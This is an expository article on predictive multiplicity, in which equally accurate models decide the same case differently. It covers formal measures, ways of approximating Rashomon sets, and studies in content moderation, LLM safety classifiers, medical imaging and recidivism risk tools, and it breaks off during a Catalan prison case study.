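# Predictive multiplicity and the consistency of AI safety policies

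## Equally accurate models that decide the same case differently

Predictive multiplicity occurs when several machine learning models perform about equally well overall but give conflicting decisions on the same case. *Algorithmic Arbitrariness in Content Moderation* (Gomez, Machado and colleagues, 2024) gives a hypothetical example in which a social media platform's model for removing toxic posts blocks a piece of journalism if it was trained with random seed 1 and allows it if it was trained with seed 42. The two versions share their training data and code and make about the same number of mistakes, and nothing in the piece itself accounts for the different decisions. The same researchers found conflicts of this kind when they retrained real moderation models.

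The moderation model here is a classifier, a program that assigns each input one label from a fixed set, in this case "toxic" or "not toxic". Its error rate is the share of cases it labels incorrectly. For toxic speech, the correct label is usually the one that human annotators chose. Developers train a classifier with an algorithm that goes through labelled examples many times and adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights, until its labels match most of the examples. Some training steps use random numbers. The random seed is the number that determines them, and nobody has a reason to prefer one seed, such as 42, to another, such as 1. In the experiments of Gomez and colleagues, the training seed set the order of the training examples and the starting weights of the part of the model that outputs the label.

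*Predictive Multiplicity in Classification* (Marx, Calmon and Ustun, 2020) formally defines predictive multiplicity using a reference model, the one a developer would normally deploy, and a tolerance, ε. The competing models are those of the same type whose error rate is at most the reference model's plus ε. If the reference model is wrong on 10% of cases and the tolerance is one percentage point, the competitors are the models that are wrong on 11% or fewer. Together they form the Rashomon set. A prediction problem exhibits predictive multiplicity if at least one model in the set gives a different prediction from the reference model on at least one case. The definition allows this tolerance because a model with slightly higher error on the training data may do better in use, so a developer would struggle to justify ruling it out.

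Predictive multiplicity requires that the models perform about equally well. Weerasooriya, Zampieri and colleagues (2023), in *Vicarious Offense and Noise Audit of Offensive Speech Classifiers*, ran nine classifiers on three million YouTube comments on American cable news videos. Exactly one of the nine flagged about 17.5% of the comments, so whether such a comment stayed up would have depended on which classifier the platform chose. But the classifiers were trained on different datasets, and the study did not show that they were equally accurate, so some of the disagreement may come from worse models.

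### The Rashomon effect

The name "Rashomon effect" comes from Akira Kurosawa's 1950 film *Rashomon*, in which four witnesses give very different accounts of the same crime. The statistician Leo Breiman introduced it to his field in *Statistical Modeling* (2001), using it for the fact that many different equations often reach about the same minimum error. His simplest example is linear regression, which predicts a number from a weighted sum of variables. If a statistician has 30 variables and wants the best equation that uses only five, there are about 140,000 possible sets, and usually many of them fit the data within 1% of the best. Breiman wrote out three such equations, and only one variable appeared in more than one of them. He also described training a small neural network 100 times on the same simple data, with new random starting weights each time. This produced 32 distinct solutions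 with about equal test error.

Breiman was mainly worried about which explanation a scientist should believe when three equally good equations rely on different variables. Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, restates his argument as the claim that the statistician cannot determine which model generated the data. But two models may rely on different variables and still label every case alike. Marx and colleagues shifted attention to cases where the labels conflict, because by 2020 lenders and courts were using such predictions to make decisions about people.

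The effect persists in larger models. D'Amour (2021), in *Revisiting Rashomon*, recounts a study he ran with 39 colleagues on image classifiers, language models, medical imaging systems and clinical risk models. For each system, the team trained several copies, usually changing only the random starting weights, and checked that the copies did about equally well on the ordinary test set. They then gave each copy "stress tests", such as pixelated images or text with the gender of the pronouns changed. Results on these tests varied much more from copy to copy, sometimes by an order of magnitude. A good test score therefore does not determine much of a model's behaviour, and D'Amour argues that the problem is worse in model families with more adjustable weights.

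Rudin, Zhong and colleagues (2024) point out in *Position* that there are many good models for many real datasets. They see this mostly as an opportunity, because a developer with a wide choice can look for a model that is simpler or easier to interpret.

### Four classifiers, each right three times in four

Marx and colleagues illustrate the mechanism with a small example of 100 data points. Each point has two features, x₁ and x₂, that are either 0 or 1, and each of the four possible combinations has 25 points. If we treat the points as posts and read the original plus and minus labels as "block" and "allow", the correct decision is to block a post when exactly one of its two features is present.

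| Group (x₁, x₂) | Correct decision | Classifier A | Classifier B | Classifier C | Classifier D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | allow | allow | allow | allow | **block** |
| (0, 1) | block | block | block | **allow** | block |
| (1, 0) | block | block | **allow** | block | block |
| (1, 1) | allow | **block** | allow | allow | allow |

All four are linear classifiers. A linear classifier multiplies each feature by a weight, adds the results, and blocks the post if the total passes a threshold. This is equivalent to drawing one straight line between the posts to block and the posts to allow. No straight line can separate them correctly here, because the two groups to block sit at opposite corners of a square. A line can get at most three corners right, and there are four ways to do that, one for each corner it gets wrong. The table shows the errors in bold.

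Each classifier therefore errs on 25 of the 100 posts and is 75% accurate. A is wrong only on group (1, 1) and B only on group (1, 0), so they disagree on those 50 posts and agree on the rest. Every other pair also disagrees on 50 posts, because each classifier errs on a different group. Exactly one of the four classifiers is wrong on each post, so the decision on every post depends on which classifier is used. Testing them on new data of the same kind would not show one to be more accurate than the others.

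The example is extreme because the two classifiers disagree on half of the cases, the most possible when each is wrong on a quarter of them.

### Why many good models exist

Parikh (2026), in *Why are there many equally good models?*, sorts the causes into statistical, structural and procedural ones.

The statistical cause is that the sample contains too little information. With few examples, a better model and a worse one can have the same measured error. The gap between measured and true error shrinks roughly with the square root of the number of examples, so halving it takes about four times the data. Noisy labels add to the problem, partly because they make complex models unreliable on new cases, which leads developers to use simpler kinds of model. Within a simpler kind, a larger fraction of the models tends to perform about equally well. The statistical part of multiplicity shrinks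 as data accumulate and vanishes in the limit.

Adding more data of the same type does not remove the structural causes of multiplicity. One cause is that many different sets of weights can give a neural network about equally low error, and training finds only one of them. Another is missing information. A moderation model that sees only the text of a post may be unable to tell an insult from a joke between friends, and a million more posts without that context would not resolve the ambiguity. Resolving it would take different data or an added assumption.

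Procedural causes come from how developers search for a model. They start from random weights, present the examples in random order, stop before the search is complete, and restrict the kind of model they consider. Better algorithms or a wider class of models could in principle reduce this part of the multiplicity, but the computing required often makes that impractical. The conflict in the four-classifier example is procedural. With a million posts in the same proportions, the four would still tie, but a model that could draw a curved boundary would classify every post correctly, and the conflict would disappear.

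So only the statistical cause reliably shrinks with more data. Parikh concedes that the causes are hard to separate in practice. A random seed, for example, is procedural, but it matters largely because the landscape has many valleys where the search can end. Ganesh, Taïk and Farnadi (2025), in *Systemizing Multiplicity*, focus instead on the developer's choices. Some are deliberate, such as adding a fairness constraint. Others follow convention, such as using a popular type of model. For a third group, which includes the seed, nobody knows the effect until the model has been trained and tested.

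### Error and uncertainty

Multiplicity is disagreement between equally accurate models, whereas an error is a mismatch between one model's decision and the correct one. If every good model blocks the same harmless post, they are all wrong, but there is no multiplicity. When two classifiers choose between two labels and disagree, one of them must be right. Replacing one with the other corrects the decision for some people and makes it wrong for others, while the error rate barely changes. Neither the error rate nor a close inspection of the deployed model can therefore reveal multiplicity. Gomez and colleagues stress that it becomes visible only when someone compares several models.

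They liken the situation to a judge who flips a coin to decide a case. The comparison fits the choice of model, but it can mislead about what happens afterwards, because a trained classifier of the kind they studied normally gives the same post the same label every time. The coin is flipped once, during training, and the result applies to everyone whose posts go through that model.

Multiplicity is also different from uncertainty. A classifier usually computes a score between 0 and 1 and blocks a post if the score passes a threshold. One version might score a post at 0.95 and an equally accurate version might score it at 0.10, so both are confident but they reach opposite decisions. On another post, all the good versions might score 0.55, just over the threshold, so they all block it with low confidence. Ganesh and colleagues define both quantities as the entropy, or spread, of predictions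 over a collection of models. Uncertainty is measured over every possible model, weighted by its probability given the data, while multiplicity is measured only over the Rashomon set, the models that a developer might really deploy.

The same contrast appears in newer work on language models. Gondil (2026), in *Do Language Models Know When They'll Refuse?*, asked four models to predict whether they would refuse each of 300 requests, and then made the requests in a fresh conversation. The predictions were good overall but noticeably weaker near the boundary between what a model answers and what it refuses. Claude Sonnet 4.5 made high-confidence predictions in 85% of cases, and 98.3% of those were right. This is useful to anyone running that particular model, but it is not evidence of whether a copy trained with another seed would refuse the same requests.

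### Five reasons why a safety decision may differ

A chatbot makes a decision much like the moderation model's when it answers or refuses a request. Developers train language models to follow ordinary requests and refuse harmful ones, largely by rewarding the answers that people prefer. *Are LLMs Good Safety Agents or a Propaganda Engine?* (2025) distinguishes complete refusals from partial ones, in which the model voices disapproval but still helps, and from answers with no refusal.

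Many systems add a guard model, a separate classifier that labels prompts or answers as safe or unsafe. *Guardian-as-an-Advisor* (2026) describes examples such as Llama Guard 3, which returns a safe or unsafe label with the categories of harm involved, and WildGuard, which also labels whether an answer is a refusal. These systems apply a safety policy, the rules for what a system should refuse, remove or allow. Some developers also publish a model specification, a written description of how their models should behave, which some of them call a constitution.

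Guard models that flag similar shares of answers as unsafe can still disagree considerably about which answers are unsafe. In *RAG-Safety-Bench* (2026), a test of language models that answer from retrieved documents, three guard models flagged 14%, 17% and 20% of answers. Two of the three pairs agreed only moderately on individual answers, with Cohen's kappa values of 0.47 and 0.48, while the third pair reached 0.66. A kappa of 0 means the agreement expected by chance, and 1 means perfect agreement.

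Two safety decisions on what seems to be the same request may conflict because they came from different trained models or from different samples of the same model, because the request was worded differently, because the policy is ambiguous, or because a judge made a mistake. Only a conflict between different trained models is predictive multiplicity in the strict sense, and only if the models perform about equally well.

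*ufakzeka-1* (2026) describes a small Turkish language model trained three times with the same recipe but different seeds. Two of the models scored 80.2 and 81.2 on helpfulness, but failed 30 and 59 times on a test of how the model handles its own identity. These totals don't show how many individual questions the models disagreed on.

A single model can also decide the same case differently from one run to the next. Language models usually pick each word at random from weighted options, so changing the sampling seed may change the answer. *DynaGuard* (2025) repeated its evaluations of guard models with different seeds on seven sets of test cases. ShieldGemma's scores had a standard deviation of 5 to 12 points out of 100, depending on the test set, while the standard deviation for GuardReasoner-8B was below 2 points on all seven.

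Decisions can also differ because the wording changed, but this is a different kind of reason because the models are no longer judging the same input. *Who Speaks Matters* (2024) added markers of the speaker's ethnicity to English text and found that this changed some of the hate-speech labels given by four language models. Whether such a change is a fault depends on the policy. The speaker's identity can affect whether a phrase is hateful, but if the policy ignores the speaker, the label should stay the same.

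The policy may also permit more than one answer. For *Guarding with Judgment* (2026), two people labelled 27,819 items with one of four actions: allow, warn, review or refuse. They chose the same action for 85.5% of the items and disagreed on the other 4,032. Some of those disagreements will be careless mistakes, but where careful people read the same rule differently, a model has no single correct decision to learn.

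Finally, an apparent change in decision may be a labeling error. Researchers often use a language model (a "judge model") or a smaller classifier to label another model's answers, and both make mistakes. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compared WildGuard's refusal labels with those of three human annotators on answers to the 450 prompts in XSTest, a test set that mixes unsafe requests with harmless ones that look similar. This mix makes refusals comparatively hard to identify. WildGuard matched the human consensus on 96.3% of answers, and a simple search for stock refusal phrases matched it on 90.0%. If a judge mislabels answers at random at WildGuard's error rate of 3.7%, it will give two refusals different labels about 7% of the time. The real figure could be lower, because a judge may well repeat its mistakes on similar answers, or higher, because the comparison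 left out answers on which the annotators disagreed.

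## How disagreement between models is measured

To measure predictive multiplicity, a researcher needs a set of competing models and a rule for counting their disagreements. Some rules give one number for a whole dataset, such as the share of posts whose label depends on the choice of model. Others give a number for a single post, and so for the person who wrote it.

The set comes first. Let h₀ be the reference model, H the kind of model under consideration (all linear classifiers, say), and err(h) the error rate of a model h. For a tolerance ε, Marx and colleagues define the Rashomon set as

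R(ε) = { h in H : err(h) ≤ err(h₀) + ε }.

Other researchers use the same name for slightly different sets. Gomez and colleagues admit any model whose error is at most (1 + ε) times that of the reference model, whereas Marx and colleagues add ε to the reference error. With a reference error of 10% and an ε of 0.01, the limit is 10.1% under the first definition and 11% under the second. Marx and colleagues also count conflicts on the training data. *Data as a Lever* (2025) selects models by their performance on the training data but counts conflicts on separate test data, which is closer to the situation of someone whose post arrives after training.

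### Six ways to count conflicts

The table below gives the main measures for n cases, x₁ to xₙ, and M models. For a given case, n₁ is the number of models that block it and n₀ is the number that allow it. The third column shows each measure applied to the four classifiers from the previous section, with classifier A as the reference model.

| Measure | Formula | Four classifiers | What an affected person learns |
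|---|---|---|---|
| Ambiguity | share of cases where h(xᵢ) ≠ h₀(xᵢ) for at least one h in R(ε) | 100% | How common it is for a decision to depend on the choice of model |
| Discrepancy | largest share of cases where h(xᵢ) ≠ h₀(xᵢ), over all h in R(ε) | 50% | How many decisions one replacement of the model could change |
| Arbitrariness rate | share of cases where h(xᵢ) ≠ h′(xᵢ) for at least one pair h, h′ among the M models | 100% | How common it is for any two of the sampled models to conflict |
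| Pairwise disagreement | 2n₀n₁ / (M(M − 1)) for one case, then averaged over cases | 0.5 | How likely two randomly picked models are to conflict |
| Conflict ratio | min(n₀, n₁) / M for one case | 0.25 on every post | How evenly the models split on this person's case |
| δ-ambiguity | share of cases with a conflict ratio above δ | 100% for δ below 0.25, otherwise 0% | How many people face a split of at least a certain size |

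Marx and colleagues introduced two measures, ambiguity and discrepancy. Ambiguity is the share of cases whose decision changes under at least one competing model, and discrepancy is the largest share that changes when switching to a single competitor. Suppose model A is compared with three competitors on 100 posts. Replacing A with any one of them changes 50 decisions, so discrepancy is 50%. Every post's decision changes under at least one of the three, so ambiguity is 100%. Marx and colleagues argue that the people counted by ambiguity should have a say in which model the developer selects and should be able to contest their predictions.

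Gomez and colleagues use the arbitrariness rate, which is the share of cases on which at least two sampled models conflict, without comparing them to a reference model. In practice it is close to ambiguity. If two models label a case differently, at least one of them must also differ from the reference model, so the arbitrariness rate cannot exceed ambiguity over the same models. The two are equal if the reference model is one of those compared. Some papers, including *Data as a Lever*, use "ambiguity" for conflicts between any two models.

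The conflict ratio is the easiest measure to explain for a single decision. *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act* (Frohnapfel, Seyfert and colleagues, 2026) proposed it as a measure companies could report under the European Union's AI law. Suppose a platform has 35 equally good filters, and 7 would block a post while 28 would allow it. The conflict ratio is 7/35, or 0.2. Pairwise disagreement on the post is 2 × 28 × 7 / (35 × 34), or about 0.33, so two filters picked at random would conflict about one time in three. Neither measure requires knowing the correct label, so the platform can compute both as soon as a post arrives.

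The threshold δ sets how much the models must disagree on a post for δ-ambiguity to count it. At δ = 0, it counts every post on which even one model disagrees with the rest. At δ = 0.4, it counts only posts on which the models divide almost evenly, so it excludes the post in the example, which is at 0.2.

*Arbitrariness and Social Prediction* (Cooper, Lee and colleagues, 2023) uses a related measure called self-consistency, the probability that two models agree on a case. It is estimated as one minus the pairwise disagreement, which gives about 0.67 for the post above. High self-consistency does not prove that the models are accurate. The paper compares all the models that a training process produces from different samples of the data, even if they differ in accuracy, so low self-consistency alone does not show predictive multiplicity. *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism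 Risk Assessment* (2026) avoids this problem by applying self-consistency to Rashomon sets.

### How much conflict a given error rate allows

Two accurate models cannot conflict very often, and Marx and colleagues worked out the limit. When there are only two labels and two models disagree on a case, exactly one of them is wrong. Every conflict therefore accounts for one error by one of the two models, and the conflicts cannot outnumber the errors of both models combined. As shares of all cases:

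share of conflicts ≤ err(h₀) + err(h) ≤ err(h₀) + err(h₀) + ε = 2 × err(h₀) + ε.

The second step uses the definition of the Rashomon set, in which no model's error exceeds that of the reference model h₀ by more than the tolerance ε. The inequality holds for every model in the set, including the one that conflicts most with h₀, so discrepancy is at most 2err(h₀) + ε.

If a content filter has a 5% error rate and the tolerance is one percentage point, discrepancy can be at most 2 × 5% + 1% = 11%. On a million posts, switching to another filter in the set could add at most 10,000 errors but change up to 110,000 decisions.

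The four classifiers reach the limit. Each has an error of 25% and the tolerance is zero, so the limit is 2 × 25% = 50%, which matches the discrepancy in the table. They reach it because no two of them are wrong about the same post. Two models agree on any post they both get wrong, so shared errors reduce the conflict. The share of conflicts is exactly err(h₀) + err(h) minus twice the share of cases that both models get wrong.

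Real models usually share errors. *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models* (Lockfisch, Schwethelm and colleagues, 2025) cites an earlier theoretical result that independently trained copies of a model should conflict on about as many cases as each gets wrong. The result requires good calibration, which means, for example, that among posts that 70% of the copies label toxic, about 70% really are toxic. Two retrained copies of the filter that is wrong on 5% of posts would then conflict on about 5% of posts, half the 10% maximum possible for two models with that error rate. The copies would share about half of their errors.

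A low error rate limits how many decisions can change when one model replaces another, but it does not limit ambiguity in the same way, because different models can be wrong about different cases. If 20 filters are each wrong about a different 5% of posts, any two of them conflict on only 10% of posts. But every post is mislabelled by exactly one filter, so every post's label depends on which filter is chosen, and ambiguity is 100%.

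### Why the number of models matters

The arbitrariness rate tends to grow as researchers train more models, which is a serious drawback. Suppose that on a certain kind of post each model has a 2% chance of departing from the usual label, independently of the others. Two models conflict if exactly one of them departs from it, which happens with probability 2 × 0.02 × 0.98, or 3.9%, however many models the researchers train. But the probability that all M models give the usual label is 0.98 to the power M, which shrinks as M grows.

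| Models compared | Expected pairwise disagreement | Chance that at least two models conflict |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3.9% | 3.9% |
| 5 | 3.9% | 9.6% |
| 10 | 3.9% | 18.3% |
| 35 | 3.9% | 50.7% |
| 100 | 3.9% | 86.7% |

Gomez and colleagues compared 35 models in their main experiment. With that many models, about half of such posts would count as conflicting, even though each model gives the usual label 98% of the time. An arbitrariness rate is therefore hard to interpret without the number of models, and rates from studies with different numbers of models are not comparable.

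Disagreement may also be concentrated on a few cases. Suppose the models are unanimous on 92.2% of posts, and each model's decision on the remaining 7.8% is in effect a coin flip. Average pairwise disagreement is again 3.9%, but the arbitrariness rate is about 7.8% with ten models and barely rises after that. The same pairwise disagreement can therefore occur with an arbitrariness rate of 8% or of 51%. At 8%, a small group gets decisions that are close to random, whereas at 51% a large group runs a small risk. Lockfisch and colleagues found that disagreement among their medical image classifiers was concentrated on particular images, which is closer to the coin-flip case. Readers can tell these situations apart if a report gives both measures, or better still δ-ambiguity at several values of δ.

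Comparing only a few models causes a different problem. With five models, the conflict ratio can only be 0, 0.2 or 0.4, and another five might give a different value. *Measuring consistency via ensemble margin and local prediction variability* (Banerjee, Marrinan and Sarwate, 2026) makes a similar point about ensembles, groups of models whose averaged outputs give one decision. Two small ensembles from the same training procedure can still decide a borderline case differently.

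### Conflicts between scores

All these measures compare final labels rather than the scores behind them. *Rashomon Capacity* (Hsu and Calmon, 2022) points out that this can exaggerate disagreement. If one model gives a post a toxicity score of 0.49 and another gives it 0.51, a threshold of 0.5 turns nearly identical outputs into opposite decisions.

Their alternative, Rashomon capacity, measures how far apart the scores are. For a case x, each model h outputs a probability for every label, written h(x). The capacity is 2 to the power C, where

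C = max over weights w, min over q, of the weighted average of KL(h(x) ‖ q).

Here q is the set of probabilities closest overall to the models' outputs, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. The weights w set how much each model counts, and are chosen to make the spread as large as possible. The result is 1 if all the models give the same scores, and equals the number of labels if, for each label, some model is certain of it. With two labels, scores of 0.49 and 0.51 give a capacity of about 1.0002, whereas scores of 0.95 and 0.10 give about 1.5. Hsu and Calmon also proved that producing the full value takes at most one model per label. A decision to block or allow has two labels, so a developer could show the affected person just two models that capture the whole spread.

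Models can also disagree about risk when their yes-or-no predictions match. Watson-Daniels, Parkes and Ustun (2022), in *Predictive Multiplicity in Probabilistic Classification*, give an example in which two models make the same yes-or-no predictions, but one puts a person's risk at 9.3% and the other at 40.0%. That difference matters to a doctor or a judge who sees the percentage. Watson-Daniels and colleagues therefore report a viable prediction range, the lowest and highest risk that any competing model assigns to the person. They also define versions of ambiguity and discrepancy that count a conflict when the risk estimate changes by at least δ. This δ is a difference in risk, unlike the δ of Frohnapfel and colleagues, which is a share of models.

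For a block-or-allow decision, the label determines what happens to the post. If the threshold is 0.5, a post that scores 0.51 is blocked even if other models score it just below 0.5. Scores are more useful for explaining why models disagree. A narrow spread around the threshold suggests a borderline case, while a wide spread suggests that the models have learned different things.

### Finding the competing models

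For linear classifiers, Marx and colleagues could search the whole Rashomon set without listing its members. They used integer programming, which solves optimisation problems where some unknowns must be whole numbers. To find the discrepancy, they gave each case a variable that is 1 if a candidate classifier agrees with the reference model and 0 if not. The solver then looks for the classifier with the fewest agreements among those whose error is within the tolerance. To find the ambiguity, the solver searches once per case for the most accurate linear classifier that gives that case the opposite label. The case counts as ambiguous if that classifier's error is within the tolerance. If the solver runs out of time, it still returns upper and lower bounds on the answer.

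The same team tested how much a simpler method would miss. They trained 1,100 linear classifiers on data about rearrests in the United States, varying only the penalties that keep the weights small, and compared the ones that performed well. This comparison gave an ambiguity of 10% and a discrepancy of 7%, while the exact search, with a tolerance of one percentage point, gave 44% and 17%. They concluded that comparing a sample of models can reveal multiplicity but cannot rule it out.

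An exact search is infeasible for large neural networks. *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026) calls the computation "generally intractable" and instead uses an "empirical Rashomon set", the good models that a particular training procedure produces. Researchers usually collect one by retraining the model with new random seeds and discarding the copies that perform too poorly. Gomez and colleagues retrained their main moderation model 40 times and kept 35 copies. They retrained a second model 20 times and kept 16.

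*Dropout-Based Rashomon Set Exploration for Efficient Predictive Multiplicity Estimation* (Hsu, Li and colleagues, 2024) compares retraining with two alternatives on six small financial and medical datasets. Adversarial weight perturbation adjusts a trained network's weights to push the score for a chosen case towards each label in turn, while keeping overall performance within the tolerance. Dropout randomly switches off parts of a trained network or adds noise to its weights. Adversarial perturbation found the most disagreement. Dropout mostly found more than retraining, which found almost no ambiguity on two of the datasets. Dropout was 29 to 306 times faster per model than retraining, while adversarial perturbation took more than 1,000 times as long as dropout. On very large networks, however, dropout may stay too close to the original model and find less disagreement than retraining.

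Hsu and colleagues treat the method that finds more conflict as the better one, because any estimate from part of the Rashomon set is too low. This is correct for ambiguity, discrepancy and Rashomon capacity, which can only rise or stay the same as models are added, but not for pairwise disagreement or the conflict ratio, which are averages or proportions and can rise or fall.

Measured disagreement also depends on which models are counted. Adversarial perturbation can find a model that no developer would have produced by ordinary training. Such a model matters if a rejected applicant asks whether any equally good model would have accepted them, but much less if they ask how likely they were to be accepted had the developer run the training again. Retraining is a more direct way to estimate that chance, which seems the more natural thing to ask about when the decision depended on a random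 seed.

### Choosing the tolerance

A larger tolerance admits more models, so ambiguity and discrepancy can only rise with it. A researcher who picks a large tolerance can make almost any prediction problem look arbitrary. Gomez and colleagues note that no standard method exists for choosing the tolerance, and that most papers show how their results vary with it. Marx and colleagues do this by computing ambiguity and discrepancy for every possible tolerance.

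*Model Selection and Averaging* (2026) mentions two ways to set the error tolerance. A developer can decide how much extra error is acceptable in practice, or use statistics to determine which models can be distinguished. Marx and colleagues favour a statistical approach, with a tolerance wide enough that the set probably includes the model that would do best in use. Watson-Daniels and colleagues similarly want the tolerance to reflect the developer's uncertainty about the reference model's performance.

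Gomez et al. and Lockfisch et al. both use a method based on Clopper–Pearson intervals, which give the range of true error rates compatible with the number of mistakes a model makes on a test. Lockfisch et al. start from the most accurate model and find the smallest drop in accuracy at which a statistical test at the 95% level would reject the hypothesis that two models have the same true error rate. Models with a smaller drop than this stay in the set.

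A statistical tolerance replaces an arbitrary number with a conventional one, but the result depends heavily on the size of the test set. If a model makes mistakes on 10% of 100 test cases, the 95% interval for its true error runs from about 5% to 18%. With 10,000 test cases, it runs from about 9.4% to 10.6%. Lockfisch and colleagues trained 1,000 medical image classifiers for their main experiments, in 20 groups of 50. The statistical test could exclude only two of them, although accuracy varied by up to 16% in one group. Some of those models may really have been worse, but there were too few data to show it. The tolerance identifies models that the evidence cannot separate, without establishing that they are equally good. A larger test set might expose the weaker ones and so remove some of the apparent multiplicity.

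### Retraining on the same data and on resampled data

Researchers who retrain a model to approximate the Rashomon set must decide what to vary. Frohnapfel and colleagues tested whether changing the seed and the training settings is enough, or whether the training data should change too. They used decision trees, which classify a case through a series of yes-or-no questions. In every condition, they varied the tree's depth, the rule for choosing questions and the seed.

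Their first experiment used artificial data with a known right answer. They drew points from four round clusters on a plane. One cluster had only label 0 and another, far away, had only label 1. The other two lay between them, exactly on top of each other, and had opposite labels. A point in this overlap is equally likely to have either label, so good models should split evenly on it, with a conflict ratio of 0.5. Everywhere else the conflict ratio should be 0. Half of the points lay in the overlap, so δ-ambiguity should be 50% for every δ below 0.5.

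They then built four collections of models:

- 10,000 trees, all trained on the same 8,000 points
- 200 trees, each trained on 800 points drawn at random, with replacement, from those 8,000
- 10,000 trees trained in the same resampled way
- 10,000 trees, each trained on 8,000 entirely new points

The trees that shared a training set behaved alike even in the overlap, so they missed much of the conflict. The trees trained on new data recovered the true conflict ratios. Resampling the original points, a technique called bootstrapping, came close even with 200 trees and fell noticeably short only at high values of δ. This is useful because a developer can nearly always resample existing data but can rarely collect thousands of new datasets. Using more models also did not make up for a lack of variety among them, since 200 trees trained on resampled data found more conflict than 10,000 trained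 on fixed data.

The second experiment used data from the American Community Survey, a large US Census Bureau survey, to predict whether a person in California has a job. The researchers trained 253 trees in each of six conditions, using samples of 7,000 people. Retraining on fixed data again revealed the least conflict, and leaving out one of the 13 features at random for each tree revealed only slightly more. Adding small random errors to the data, bootstrapping, and drawing a new sample for each tree all revealed more than either, and identified largely the same people as affected. The pattern also held for neural networks and for XGBoost, a method that combines many trees.

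Nobody knows the true conflict ratios for the census data, so this experiment shows that changing the data reveals more conflict, but not whether the larger figure is correct. Bootstrapping even found more near-even splits than new samples did, possibly because each bootstrapped tree learned from fewer distinct people and was less reliable. The tolerance was ten percentage points in both main experiments, which would have let many such trees through. The set for the census data included trees with 67.6% accuracy alongside a best tree with 77.6%, and few developers would regard those as equally good. The runs with neural networks and XGBoost are more convincing on this point because they found the same pattern with a tolerance of only two points.

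Frohnapfel and colleagues also checked retraining against TreeFARMS, an algorithm that can list every good decision tree of a certain simple kind. On data about reoffending, TreeFARMS found more than two million trees, with an ambiguity of 52.0%, while just 500 retrained trees gave 48.0%. For larger values of δ, the retraining figures were too high on two of the three datasets and too low on the third. The researchers attribute this to TreeFARMS counting every good tree equally, while retraining mostly produces the trees that developers would actually get.

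This is much better than the 10% against 44% that Marx and colleagues found with their simpler method, probably because Frohnapfel and colleagues varied the data as well as the settings. But the check covers only small decision trees, since nobody can list all the good versions of a large neural network. A conflict ratio above zero proves that at least two of the sampled models disagree about a person, but a ratio of zero may only mean that the researchers did not train a model that disagrees with the others.

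Whether to resample the training data also depends on which sources of chance the measurement should include. Changing only the seed doesn't show how much a model's decisions depend on which examples happened to be in the training set. People affected by those decisions have no more control over the examples than over the seed. Gomez et al. and Lockfisch et al. changed only the seed, so their figures probably understate how many decisions would change if the training data varied too.

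## Disagreement over individuals in criminal justice, medicine and lending

Equally accurate models tend to disagree most often about people near the decision boundary and in cases where outcomes are noisy, the data contain few similar people, or even the best model makes many mistakes. The field's best-known numbers come from predictions of reoffending, which often meet all of these conditions.

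Marx and colleagues used eight datasets on recidivism (reoffending) in the United States. Two came from records that the news organisation ProPublica compiled in 2016 while investigating COMPAS, a commercial tool that scores a defendant's risk of reoffending. Marx and colleagues trained their own linear classifiers on these records, using 18 features such as age and number of prior offences, and did not test COMPAS itself. The dataset on rearrest for any charge covered 5,380 people. The best classifier was wrong on 32.7% of the training cases, which were balanced so that a coin flip would be wrong on half.

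In an exact search on the COMPAS dataset, switching to a classifier one percentage point less accurate could change about 17% of predictions. For 44% of people, the prediction depended on which model within that tolerance was chosen. This share, called ambiguity, ranged from 4% to 53% across the eight datasets, so the COMPAS figure is towards the high end.

These numbers are still well below the theoretical limit. With an error of 32.7% and a tolerance of one point, two classifiers could have conflicted on up to 66.4% of people. The actual pair conflicted on 16.8% of the training cases, so they shared most of their mistakes and were both wrong about roughly a quarter of those cases.

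### Where the conflicts fall

Watson-Daniels and colleagues examined the causes using artificial data, changing one property at a time. They counted a risk estimate as ambiguous if some competing model changed it by at least 20 percentage points. The share of ambiguous estimates rose from 1% when people with and without the predicted outcome were easy to tell apart to 21% when the two classes overlapped more. Outliers close to the decision boundary were much more prone to ambiguity than those far from it. In another test, the data contained a large group and a small one with different patterns, and the small group had far more ambiguity when it was outnumbered ten to one. This is probably because a model loses little overall accuracy by fitting the small group badly, so competing models can treat its members very differently.

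Seven real datasets from medicine, lending and criminal justice showed similar patterns. In data on breast cancer screening, every patient with an estimated risk between 45% and 55% was ambiguous. Across the datasets, fewer than 10% of cases with more than 20 exact duplicates were ambiguous. This makes sense because a model must give identical records the same score, so changing the estimate for one of these people changes it for all of them, which usually lowers accuracy more than changing a single person's estimate would.

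*Uncertainty of risk estimates from clinical prediction models* warns that developers build many clinical models on datasets that are too small, which makes the estimates for individual patients unstable. The medical image classifiers of Lockfisch and colleagues fit this account. Fifty copies of a network trained on 11,959 blood cell images disagreed on only 1.2% of the test images, while fifty copies of another network trained on 546 breast ultrasound images disagreed on half. But the blood cell models were also far more accurate, at about 99% against 88%, so the greater disagreement on ultrasound images could reflect a harder task as well as a smaller dataset.

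In another experiment, they kept the data fixed and replaced a small network with a larger one. Accuracy rose by 4.4 percentage points on both breast ultrasounds and retinal scans, and the share of images on which all 50 copies agreed rose by 12.8 and 9.9 points respectively. On the other three datasets, accuracy and agreement barely changed. Even where agreement rose, the large networks disagreed on some images that all the small ones had classified correctly.

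### A prison system in Catalonia

The most detailed recent study of reoffending has less alarming results than the COMPAS studies. *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment*, by Ashwin Singh and Carlos Castillo, examines RisCanvi, a risk assessment tool that Catalan prisons have used since 2009. RisCanvi uses 43 features to place inmates at low, medium or high risk, and staff consider the result when deciding matters such as parole.

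Singh and Castillo collected records of 17,542 releases between 2010 and 2019. They counted people as reoffending if they committed a new crime within five years of release and went back to prison for it. Rearrest is a poor measure of reoffending, because an arrest is not a conviction and police arrest some groups more often than others. With researchers at the Catalan justice department, they wrote a program that applied the legal definition to label the records, and refined it until its labels matched the researchers' own. They trained models on earlier releases and tested them on the 1,881 people released in 2019, of whom 29% reoffended.

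Their models are simple scoring systems that add up whole-number points for each feature and predict reoffending if the total passes a threshold. No sign of higher risk can lower the score, so progress in rehabilitation can never count against an inmate. The search had two stages:

- An integer programming solver looked for the most accurate scoring system, starting from ten different seeds.
- From each result, a second search looked for systems with nearly the same accuracy but smaller differences in error rates between groups defined by age, sex and nationality.

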